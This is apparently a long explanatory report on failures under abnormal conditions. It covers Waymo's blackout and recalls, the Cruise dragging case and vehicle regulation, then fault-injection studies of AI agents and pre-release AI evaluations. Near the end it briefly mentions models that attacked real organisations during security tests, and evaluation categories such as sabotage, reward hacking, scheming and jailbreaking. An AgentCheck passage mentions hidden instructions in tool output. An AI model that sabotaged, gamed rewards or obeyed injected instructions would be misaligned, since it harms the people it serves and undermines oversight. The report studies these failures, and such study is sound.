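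The harm was mostly delay, some of it to emergency services. SFCTA says Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff who phoned Waymo to get cars moved waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its emergency hotline, so the service meant to help with stuck cars was overloaded for the same reason the cars were stuck.

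This was a common-cause failure, and no test of one car at one dark signal could have revealed it. In such a test, the car would stop, send its request, get a reply within seconds and drive on, however many times the test was repeated. Smaller outages were not much of a test either, and Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked well in them. To find the weakness, engineers would have had to simulate several hundred cars sharing the actual number of remote assistants, or run a drill in which many cars sent requests at once.

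Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole region as without power, so cars there no longer need to send these requests. This prevents the overload, but only in power cuts. A large earthquake might also damage roads and cut off mobile networks. In *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city asked the state to consider fleet-wide failures in disasters, especially for new models with no steering wheel, which police and firefighters can't move without a tow truck. Waymo maintains that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that needs new rules.

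### Five recalls and a freeway ban

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed five recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Each followed events on public roads. Recalling a driverless taxi usually means changing its software, and since Waymo owns the whole fleet, it has no owners to notify. The filing can therefore come long after the repair. In an earlier recall of 1,212 vehicles over collisions with gates and chains, Waymo filed its report in May 2025 for software that it had replaced the previous November. The time from the first known event to the remedy is more informative:

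| What the cars did | Vehicles | First known event | Remedy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved off while a school bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | Update finished 17 November 2025 | 56 days |
| Slowed but did not stop for flood water on faster roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Limits on where and when the cars drive; final remedy still in development in May 2026 | Same day for the limits |
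| Entered construction zones on freeways | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | Update finished 29 June 2026 | 79 days |
| Drove in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | No freeway trips; final remedy still in development in late November 2026 | About seven weeks to the end of freeway trips |
| Moved off after losing sight of an officer's stop signal | 4,488 | 8 May 2026 | Update finished 6 November 2026 | 182 days |

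The school-bus problem arose from the interaction of two functions that were each reasonable. One keeps Waymo's cars from holding up buses and emergency vehicles, and the other predicts how other road users will move. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the first function caused no such trouble until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed the prediction function. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car. This is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind, although here engineers identified it within weeks.

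The update did not end the violations. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* says the school district in Austin, Texas, reported another on 1 December, and NTSB is investigating one from 12 January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked because most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The rate per mile may still have fallen considerably, since the period after the update is nearly a year, the period before it is only about two months, and the fleet grew. Even so, a system that has learned to stop for school buses should not be passing them at all. Waymo knew of no collisions from this behaviour when it filed the recall.

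An empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo restricted its cars the same day to keep them away from faster roads where flooding was likely. The restriction did not make the cars any better at dealing with deep water. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

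When Waymo started taking passengers on freeways in November 2025, it already knew that construction and police activity can be different there, as one of its engineering directors remarks in Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where work was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave more weight to avoiding some other hazard, or both. Waymo took its cars off freeways, updated them in the second half of June and began to return them on 25 June.

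The problem came back between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents. On 5 November, three of them entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, one tried to overtake highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a "traffic break", in which police weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. Waymo then narrowed the conditions for freeway driving so that its cars would encounter fewer closures. Three days later, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes, as Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports.

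On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". It noted that the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in other states. It emphasises that none of the 11 closed-lane events caused a collision or an injury, but by the rule of three, that record is compatible with about a quarter of such events being harmful.

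Waymo's hand-signal recall followed a collision at a junction on 8 May 2026. A police officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the junction appeared clear, so the car rolled forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. A human driver would have remembered the signal. The car would have passed a test with the officer in plain view throughout, because it obeyed the signal it could detect. The failure appears only if the tester hides the officer after the car has stopped.

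These cases are functional insufficiencies, which can occur without a broken sensor or a damaged computer. Some of the conditions are common, since school buses stop every school day and motorists often encounter roadworks.

### The moments after a collision

A car has to behave safely after a collision, which is itself an abnormal condition. On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then drove on, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

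The car was carrying out a safety manoeuvre. Cruise had programmed its cars to leave the traffic lane after some kinds of collision, because a stationary car in a lane can cause another crash. The software mistook the impact for a side collision, for which the programmed response was to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that one of the car's cameras still showed the woman's feet and lower legs, but the software did not identify them as a person's. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

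Pulling over after a crash is a safe state only if nobody is under the car, and the software had no reliable way to tell. Testers could have exposed this gap by placing a dummy in front of a moving car and continuing to watch after the impact. A collision test that ends at contact measures how well a car avoids people and how hard it hits them, but not what the car does in the next ten seconds.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay put after a similar crash. Its filing estimated that without the change, a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered roughly 5 million miles by then. Even if they had had no such collisions, that distance would have been too short to rule out a rate several times higher than Cruise's estimate.

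The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the accident, partly because it said Cruise had not been open about the dragging. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. Cruise later paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000 over its reporting. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### The case for Waymo

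Waymo's main defence is its overall crash record. The company currently reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million driverless miles, Kristofer Kusano and other researchers, most of them at Waymo, estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers on comparable roads. The 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 99% because there were so few serious crashes, but even a 39% reduction would be a large improvement.

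There is some support from outside the company. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) includes the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. (The number of crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but Waymo also put many more cars on the road there.)

The crash record includes crashes in unusual conditions, such as a collision in a flood or beside a police officer. The totals therefore already reflect the dangers that the cars have met so far, in the proportions in which they met them. A supporter of Waymo can fairly say that a passenger should care about the total risk. If the cars do prevent four out of five injury crashes, taking them off the road because they cope badly with construction zones could put people back into more dangerous cars with human drivers.

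It would be a mistake, though, to apply the record to every kind of road and every kind of harm.

 

The 56.7 million miles were driven before the public freeway service began, so they provide no evidence about freeways. Crash statistics also don't include delays to ambulances. And cars may enter construction zones many times without harming anyone, then kill several workers at once. California's ban takes account of the difference between freeways and ordinary streets by removing the cars from freeways and leaving them on ordinary streets, where their record is strongest.

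Waymo also argues that it can correct the whole fleet at once. Three days after the blackout, it was already sending out a software update for power cuts. When a human driver learns to wait for a hidden police officer, only that driver improves, but one software change can apply the same lesson to over 4,000 cars. The recall reports partly support this argument, since Waymo took about two weeks to install a finished update throughout the fleet in both November 2025 and June 2026. But most of the 56 and 79 days were spent noticing the pattern, finding the cause and writing the correction.

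Fast updates are also risky because they spread mistakes as easily as corrections. The August 2025 release that led cars to pass school buses reached the fleet the same way as the update meant to fix the problem.

### Approval before sale or recall after it

In the United States, no federal authority approves a car before it goes on sale. Under a 1966 law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. These standards cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but none tests whether software can drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can buy cars and check them, investigate suspected defects and order a recall. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days.

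States can add their own conditions. In California, a company needs a permit from the DMV to run driverless cars and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. Cities have no say in these decisions (SFCTA, 2026). The DMV permit depends largely on documents and assurances from the company, but the DMV can restrict or suspend it, and did so within weeks for both Cruise and Waymo.

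The European Union and many countries outside it use type approval, which means an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it can be sold, usually after an appointed laboratory has tested a sample. For fully automated vehicles, EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires the manufacturer to explain how the system handles ordinary traffic, emergencies, the limits of its operating conditions and its own failures. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, has cars tested on tracks and public roads, and receives reports once the vehicles are in use. As adopted in 2022, the regulation applied only to small series of up to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year.

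UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves while a driver stands ready to take over. It requires the approval authority to simulate an internal fault in at least one unit of the system and check the response, but forbids it to check the response to several failures at once. As with household appliances, this limit keeps the work manageable but leaves out most combinations of faults.

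After years of preparation, a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. UN regulations take effect about six months after adoption at the earliest, so this one could not apply before about January 2027. Its drafters also prepared a parallel version for countries that rely on self-certification, including the United States.

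The draft requires a system to detect its own faults and respond safely, if necessary by bringing the car to a minimal risk condition. It combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a review of its safety case, track tests, road tests and monitoring in service. The safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

It is hard to say whether type approval would have prevented the failures in San Francisco or Phoenix. An examiner might well have included roadworks and a police officer in the test drives, and could have refused approval. But type-approval tests use only one or a few cars, so examiners would discover an overloaded remote team only if someone asked about it during the audit. The examiner might also have approved the software before the August 2025 release. That release would then have needed a new assessment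 only if it counted as a change to the approved system, and a rule strict enough to require one could also have delayed the correction. Results can't yet be compared because far fewer driverless cars carry passengers in Europe than in the United States.

### Standards for cars that fail without a fault

Two voluntary standards deal with functional insufficiency more directly. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car behaves dangerously in them. For known dangerous scenarios, engineers look for the triggering conditions, improve the design or restrict where the car may drive, and then test again. Waymo's limits on driving near floods are one such restriction. To find unknown dangerous scenarios, the standard recommends long test drives and randomly varied simulations. Under the standard, developers also decide in advance how much risk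 is acceptable and how much testing would support a claim that the car meets that limit.

ISO 21448 also requires developers to keep watching for dangerous scenarios after release, because some will still be unknown at that point. When developers find one, they add it to the list of known scenarios and return to improving and testing the system. Finding a hidden weakness in service is therefore not in itself a breach of the process. The return of the freeway incursions in October is harder to excuse, because Waymo had known about that scenario since April.

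UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, is based on a safety case, in which the developer states its claims and gives the reasoning and evidence for each. The developer must also have the whole argument independently assessed. The standard doesn't prescribe particular road tests or set a pass mark. It includes long lists of prompts about hazards that developers might otherwise overlook, such as unusual road users, failed communications and mistakes in maintenance.

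For the blackout, the relevant claim might have been that a car asking for remote help will get an answer before it obstructs traffic. The evidence would have been response times from normal service, and the argument would have assumed that cars ask for help more or less independently of one another. A reviewer can easily challenge that assumption if it is written down, but may never think to question it otherwise.

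UL 4600 also calls for developers to attach measurements to their claims, with limits that would show a claim to be false. Waymo's new alarm for a surge in requests works similarly, and with a low enough limit, such an alarm might have warned the company before 5 p.m. on the day of the blackout. The standard can't guarantee that developers choose the right claims to measure, or that they act when a measurement exceeds its limit. A company can also write a long, orderly safety case around a wrong assumption, much as Boeing's assessment of MCAS followed accepted guidance on how quickly pilots would respond.

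## What do AI agents do when their tools malfunction?

A Waymo car at a dark traffic signal sometimes had to wait for an answer from outside, but AI agents depend on outside answers at almost every step. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are programs that search a database, change a booking, send a message or run code. The model writes a call, a program executes it, and the model reads the result before deciding what to do next.

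Most agent benchmarks measure how many tasks an agent completes when its tools work. To test what agents do when tools fail, researchers have borrowed fault injection from industrial testing. They put a layer of software between the model and its tools that lets most results through unchanged but delays, blocks or alters a chosen one. Suppose a user asks an agent to fill a hire car's tank to 50 litres, and the fuel gauge reads 20. The agent should add 30 litres. The layer can replace the reading with a timeout message, which is an explicit fault because the agent is told of the error. Or it can change the 20 to 28, which is a silent fault because the result is wrong but has the right form. An agent that trusts the altered reading will add 22 litres and tell the user that the tank holds 50, when it holds 42.

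The tester then compares this run with a fault-free run of the same task. This is harder than it would be with a heater, because the agent chooses its own route and may never call the faulty tool. Language models also pick their words partly at random, so two fault-free runs can end differently. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, keep as much as possible constant by recording and replaying:

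1. The agent does the task with its real tools, and the software stores every result.
2. The agent does the task again. The software answers matching calls from the recording, but alters one result.
3. If the agent then makes calls that are not in the recording, the real tools answer them.
4. A developer who has a remedy in mind, such as an automatic retry, can run the task a third time with the same fault and the remedy in place.

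### Explicit and silent faults

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) shows most clearly how much the error message matters. It covers 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark in which agents operate small simulated systems such as a file system, a travel booking service or the controls of a car. The models were three pairs from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families, each with one ordinary model and one reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

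A fifth of the trials had no fault. In the rest, the layer was set to inject one fault, once:

- a timeout
- a message that the tool was unavailable
- an error rejecting the call, as if someone had renamed one of the tool's parameters
- a silent corruption, which moved a number by 20 to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field

The analysis covers 1,694 trials, excluding those in which the agent never called the tool that was due to fail. Kraishan gave a separate model the call, the result and the agent's next words, and used it to classify whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan did not label for the model which trials contained a fault.

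| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a separate fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time across all three explicit faults. The rates for the three faults were within a point of one another, even though a timeout needs a retry, a missing tool needs a new plan, and a renamed parameter needs a rewritten call. This suggests that agents react mainly to the error message. The fairest comparison is between timeouts and silent corruption, because both typically occurred at the second step.

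Agents reported a problem 26.8% of the time even when the call had succeeded (first row), so some of the 58.8% for silent faults may be complaints they would have made anyway. If such complaints are equally common with and without a fault, agents noticed about 44% of the silent faults and 88% of the explicit ones. The assumption is crude, but the result shows that the gap is probably wider than the raw figures suggest.

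The figure for silent faults is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 71%, because there were so few tasks. The judge agreed with a human reader in 86% of the 92 trials both labelled, and an agent that noticed something without mentioning it counts as not having noticed. None of this seems enough to eliminate the 32-point gap.

In matched trials, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally well. The gap in noticing depends heavily on the Qwen pair, where it was 16.6 points. For Claude it was 6.2 points, which held up in one analysis but not in another, and for DeepSeek it was 4.0 points, which could easily be due to chance. The DeepSeek reasoning model also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so they never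 ran. Three pairs are too few to support a general rule about reasoning models, but these results give developers reason not to assume that more reasoning makes a model more cautious.

Kraishan also tried adding a line to the instructions that asked the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. In 480 trials with the two Claude models, this made no measurable difference to detection of silent faults, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. An earlier experiment by Sun and colleagues, which Kraishan cites, found that a short warning helped models catch a faulty calculator. Those models only had to judge a single output, whereas Kraishan's agents were in the middle of a task. A more specific instruction or a different model might still do better.

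### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

To measure recovery, Kraishan compared the simulated system's final state with its state after a separate fault-free run by the same model. The states matched 59.6% of the time after a timeout, but two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Most of the mismatches after timeouts would therefore have occurred anyway, and the 59.6% figure alone would overstate the harm timeouts caused.

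Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. Kraishan says this is because it is the only fault that a retry cannot fix, but that seems to conflict with the described method, in which each fault occurs once and later calls work normally. If the missing tool also came back after one call, agents may have given up on a tool that would have worked on the next try. The test could not rule out moderate harm from the other faults, because the interval for the fault-free baseline alone runs from 53% to 73%.

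The 60.4% recovery rate for silent corruption can miss harm to the user because it is based on the final state of the simulated bank. The layer altered what the agent read but not the stored records, so an agent can give the user a false account balance while the bank still ends in the correct state.

Agents that noticed a fault, meaning they treated the result as a problem, recovered about as often as agents that did not (55.6% and 55.7% of trials). But this comparison mixes different types of fault. Agents often missed silent corruption, which left the records intact, and usually noticed a missing tool, which was hard to work around. For the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were about 1.5 times as high when the agent noticed. After Kraishan also adjusted for differences between the models, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, a difference that could have been due to chance.

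Agents also lost time to repeated calls after a fault. They called the same tool at least three times in a row in 12.5% to 22.2% of trials, depending on the fault. They nearly always changed something between attempts, and fewer than 2% of trials contained three identical calls in a row. About a quarter of all trials ended because the agent reached the limit of 15 calls, but this was almost as common in trials without a fault.

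### Why another study found almost no weakness

A group at Princeton University reached a much more cheerful result. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used 26 airline customer-service tasks from a benchmark called τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each call to a tool had a 20% chance of triggering a fault. Their score for fault robustness is a ratio:

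fault robustness = share of tasks solved with faults ÷ share of tasks solved without faults, with a maximum of 1

If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks normally and 54 with faults, its score is 0.90. A much weaker agent that goes from 20 tasks to 18 also scores 0.90, because the score measures the fraction of its normal performance that an agent keeps. An agent that solves more tasks with faults than without scores 1.

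Most of the 15 models scored close to 1. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle real technical failures gracefully, and they find it odd that some of the same models have trouble when a user merely rewords a request.

The choice of faults explains part of this success. Timeouts made up 30% of the faults, internal server errors 25%, refusals because of too many requests 20%, and failed connections 15%. These explicit errors account for 90% of the faults, and Kraishan's agents noticed explicit errors more than nine times out of ten. The remaining 10% were truncated, malformed or empty results. No fault was a complete, well-formed result with a wrong value, like the altered fuel reading.

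The injection layer may have made the test easier still. According to the published outline of the code, the layer itself retries a failed call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent receives an error only if all three attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%. If the experiments ran this code as printed, only about 2% of calls (10.5% of 20%) reached the agent with a fault. In a task with ten calls, there would be a 19% chance of any fault at all. An agent that gave up at the first error would then still score about 0.81. With faults on a full 20% of calls, it would score 0.11. (The accompanying text describes the retries as the agent's own, so the actual program may differ.)

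A ratio based on completed tasks can also hide silent faults. Dividing Kraishan's recovery rates by the fault-free 63.3% gives a rough equivalent of the Princeton score: 0.94 for timeouts, 0.63 for the missing tool and 0.95 for silent corruption. Silent corruption looks the most harmless by this measure, even though agents missed it most often. Adding silent faults to the Princeton mix might therefore not have lowered the scores much, unless a wrong value led to a wrong answer or a wrong booking. In GAIA, a wrong answer does lower the score, because the benchmark compares each final answer with the correct one.

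Rabanser and colleagues say that the faults they tested cover only some of those that agents meet in practice, and they call for benchmarks that generate a wider range. The high scores they report are good evidence that agents, including those built on models from 2024, cope with occasional, temporary and clearly marked errors, but they don't show how agents handle tools that return wrong values.

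### The same pattern in AgentCheck

Mazumder and Lia used the same software to test five agents on both kinds of fault. The test had 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 types of fault. An agent passed if it reported an explicit error without inventing a result, or recognised that data delivered without an error message were defective. Two of the agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different versions of the surrounding program, and the other three used DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 mini.

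| Fault | Kind | Average passes out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Tool execution | 8.6 |
| Server error | Tool execution | 9.4 |
| Permission denied | Tool execution | 8.8 |
| Renamed or missing field | Tool execution | 10.0 |
| Out-of-date value | Data quality | 5.0 |
| Two tools contradict each other | Data quality | 5.2 |
| Answer to a different question | Data quality | 4.6 |
| Empty result without an error | Data quality | 4.2 |

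The agents passed 92% of the tests in the upper half of the table and 47.5% of those in the lower half. The remaining four types were attacks, such as hidden instructions in a tool's output, and the agents averaged between 7.8 and 10 passes on them. All five agents did worst on data quality. DeepSeek, the strongest overall, passed 29 of its 40 tests in that group.

One task asked for the current population of India. The software replaced the current figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, but the result still included the year. Three of the five agents presented the old figure as current. DeepSeek noted that it was out of date and added a newer estimate, and GPT-4.1 mini gave a figure for 2024.

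The agreement with Kraishan is encouraging because the two studies used different tasks, different scoring methods and mostly different models. But Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves, while most of the tool-execution scenarios came from an existing benchmark. Harder tests could therefore explain some of the gap, and they advise treating the finding as a hypothesis. Small differences between agents are also unreliable, since Llama passed eight of ten server-error tests in the main comparison but only five of ten when it repeated them as the baseline for another experiment.

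Another experiment tested several remedies on Llama, the weakest agent. Automatic retries raised its passes on timeouts from three to ten, but its passes on out-of-date values fell from four to three. Asking again helps when the first answer is missing, but a database with an old figure will usually return it again. Retries also raised the passes on refused permissions from three to ten, because the software had altered only one response and the second attempt got through. That improvement would be unlikely in real use, where a user who lacks permission normally still lacks it on the next attempt.

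### When is believing a false value the agent's mistake?

Even an attentive agent can miss some silent faults. If a fuel gauge reads 28 litres when the tank contains 20, and nothing contradicts the reading, the agent has no way to know it is wrong. But if the gauge reads 80 litres and the tank's capacity is 60, the agent has the evidence it needs to detect the fault. Kraishan's 58.8% figure combines faults that an attentive reader could have caught with faults that perhaps nobody could.

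*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by tracking when contrary evidence becomes visible to an agent. It reports 1,191 trials with faults injected into simulated airline and shop systems, using five models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. An agent "adopts" a false value if it acts on the value or repeats it as fact, but not if it only looks the value up again to check it.

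Evidence counts as contrary only if it comes from a source at least as authoritative as the false value, concerns the same booking or item at the same stage, and is unaffected by the injected fault. Together with what the agent already knows, it must also be enough to show that the value is false. He and colleagues used only cases in which the agent could get such evidence through ordinary calls before it needed the value.

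In one of their faults, a customer asks for a change to a flight reservation. The layer blocks the change but returns a message of success. An agent that looks up the reservation again will see that nothing has changed, and one that doesn't will tell the customer that the new flight is booked. Their published results for the 141 main trials of this fault add up as follows:

| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Trials | Agent adopted the false success |
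|---|---|---|
| Before it first relied on the result | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Of the 101 agents that adopted the false claim, 44 saw contrary evidence. Seventeen of those ignored it, and the other 27 saw it only after they had told the customer or acted.

Those 17 cases are plainly the agent's mistake, but the remaining 84 are more debatable. Most human clerks would also accept a success message from a normally reliable booking system. But one more lookup would have exposed the problem, and some models routinely made one. Luna, the smaller GPT-5.6 model, looked up the reservation in time in all 29 of its trials and adopted the false claim once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never looked it up in time in 30 trials and adopted the claim every time. Whether an agent should check depends on the stakes. A lookup would be sensible after a large payment but excessive after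 every seat change.

In another fault, the layer moved the return date of a round trip to before the outbound date, and the same result showed both dates. The agent accepted the impossible date in all 149 main trials. Agents also adopted a falsified payment method in 89 of 150 trials, although the contrary evidence was in view. These results show that agents can miss a silent fault even when they need no further lookup to detect it.

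Tool design strongly affected how often agents checked. In 115 matched trials with the blocked flight change, He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation. The number of trials in which agents reread it fell from 61 to 18, and in none of those 18 did they do so in time. Adoption rose from 76 trials to all 115. In Kraishan's trials, a general instruction to check results had no effect. A prompt to look up a particular record may work better than a request to be careful, though no one has compared the two in the same experiment.

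Seeing the unchanged reservation still helped after an agent had relied on the false success. Of the 27 agents that first saw it then, 26 had dropped the false claim by the end. Of the 17 that had seen it beforehand and relied on the false success anyway, 14 still maintained the claim. But withdrawing a claim does not reverse what the agent did in the meantime, such as cancelling the customer's hotel for the original dates.

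The study also gives reason for caution about automatic scoring. The best method that He and colleagues tried on the full set of reference trials detected 82% of adoptions, but it also flagged 16 of 30 faulted trials in which the agent had not adopted the false value. It succeeded only about half the time in identifying the exact step where the agent first relied on the value.

### When the action may already have happened

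A lost reply is especially hard to handle when the call was meant to change something. Suppose an agent asks a system to issue a refund and the connection breaks before the answer arrives. The customer may get two refunds if the agent repeats the request, or none if it assumes the first request succeeded.

The standard protection against duplicates is idempotency, where repeating a request has no further effect. The agent's software attaches the same key to every attempt at a request, and the receiving system ignores any request whose key it has already processed. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tests whether this is enough. Xu recorded 96 model responses and replayed them through several versions of a runtime, the software that executes a model's calls. Xu interrupted the process at chosen points, such as just after an action had taken effect but before the runtime had noted its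 completion. A separate record in the receiving system showed what had really happened.

In 200 trials with crashes or repeated requests, three simple runtimes each carried out an action more than once in 117 cases, while the full version never did. The full version used identifying keys, recorded each action in a ledger before starting it, and checked with the receiving system after a crash to see whether the action had taken effect.

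Xu then removed parts of the full version. Without reconciliation, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials with a crash just after the action, the runtime could not determine whether the action had happened. With reconciliation, it could in all 100. A refund system with only the keys would never pay twice, but after a crash its operator might not know whether it had paid at all.

The simple runtimes avoided duplicates only when an action required a particular starting state. A second attempt to close an open case, for example, failed because the first had already closed it. Designers can use this property for some actions, but not for messages or alerts, which a system can always send again.

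With full protection, the runtime completed about 42 actions per second on the Linux machine, compared with 319 for the simplest version. It also marked an action as complete only after storing evidence of it, so when Xu made this storage fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. By contrast, a simple check for unauthorised actions blocked all 100 that Xu tried, with no measurable loss of speed.

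By the rule of three, zero duplicates in 200 trials would put the rate below 1.5% if the trials were independent. They were not, because all the trials in the study reused material from 24 constructed cases. Xu wrote both the runtimes and the receiving system, and the work is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. No model was running during the trials, so they show what the software did after a crash but not how an agent would have reacted to the uncertainty. Still, the remedy of looking up the record fits the airline example well. The airline system reported a change that had never taken place, while here the system fails to report an action that has, and the record would show what happened in either case.

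### What the agent tests leave out

Hardly any of these tests include several related faults. Kraishan injected one fault per trial, and so did Mazumder and Lia, who note that they did not evaluate combined or cascading failures. In the Princeton tests, several calls in one task could fail, but the layer triggered each failure separately. An outage at a cloud provider might disable an agent's search tool, its backup search tool and its means of alerting a human at once. Like the San Francisco blackout, this would be a common-cause failure, which separate random faults do not reproduce.

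The tasks are also short. Kraishan stopped agents after 15 calls and Mazumder and Lia after ten steps, while He and colleagues allowed up to 60. Companies increasingly want agents that work for hours, and over that time a small risk per call adds up. Suppose one tool result in 10,000 is silently wrong and the agent misses 41% of such errors, as in Kraishan's trials. The chance of accepting at least one wrong value is then about 0.04% in a task with ten calls and about 34% in a project with 10,000. The agent may also build hundreds of later steps on the wrong value, which no short test can show.

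All the harm in these studies is simulated, and most of it concerns bookings, files and records. None of the agents controlled a machine that could injure someone, so the results do not show how an agent would respond to a false pressure reading in a chemical plant.

Many of the models tested are small or old, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 in Kraishan's study, and no study covers the most capable models available in the autumn of 2026. Stronger models may notice more faults, but it would be rash to assume that the problem has gone away. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much better than Llama on silent faults in AgentCheck, but it accepted every false success message in the airline trials. GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the impossible return dates.

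The experiments measure what agents do after a tool fails, but the researchers chose how often that happened. To estimate the risk in service, a company also needs to know how often its own tools return wrong values. It can count explicit errors fairly easily from ordinary logs. Silent errors don't show up there, so to count them the company would have to compare a sample of tool results with the underlying records. None of the five studies reports such a count.

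## Do pre-release evaluations of frontier AI models cover abnormal conditions?

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, test each new model before release and publish many of the results in a document called a system card. Most published tests vary what users ask for or switch off some of the safeguards. Tests in which the model's surroundings malfunction seem to have been rare until the summer of 2026, when several models attacked real organisations during security tests.

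| What the tester changes | Comparable test of a heater | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: users make ordinary requests | Run it in a tidy living room | Share of harmful answers, share of harmless requests refused |
| The user: someone tries to get around the safeguards | Let someone try to defeat the cut-out | Share of attacks that succeed |
| The safeguards: filters and monitors are off | Bypass the cut-out and see how hot it gets | Share of dangerous tasks the model can complete |
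| The environment: wrong permissions, an impossible task or a misconfigured network | Make the thermostat stick | Share of runs with a harmful or unauthorised action |

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, lists tests of safeguards, users' wellbeing, honesty and dangerous capabilities. It also includes an alignment assessment, which checks whether a model acts in ways its developer did not intend, such as sabotage or reward hacking (getting a good score through a shortcut instead of doing the task). In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models. OpenAI's tests covered conflicting instructions, jailbreaking (talking a model out of its restrictions), invented facts and scheming. According to Business Standard, Google reports content safety and advanced capabilities separately for its Gemini models and has specialist teams attack the models.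 None of these categories is specifically about a broken environment, although a test for reward hacking can include an impossible task.

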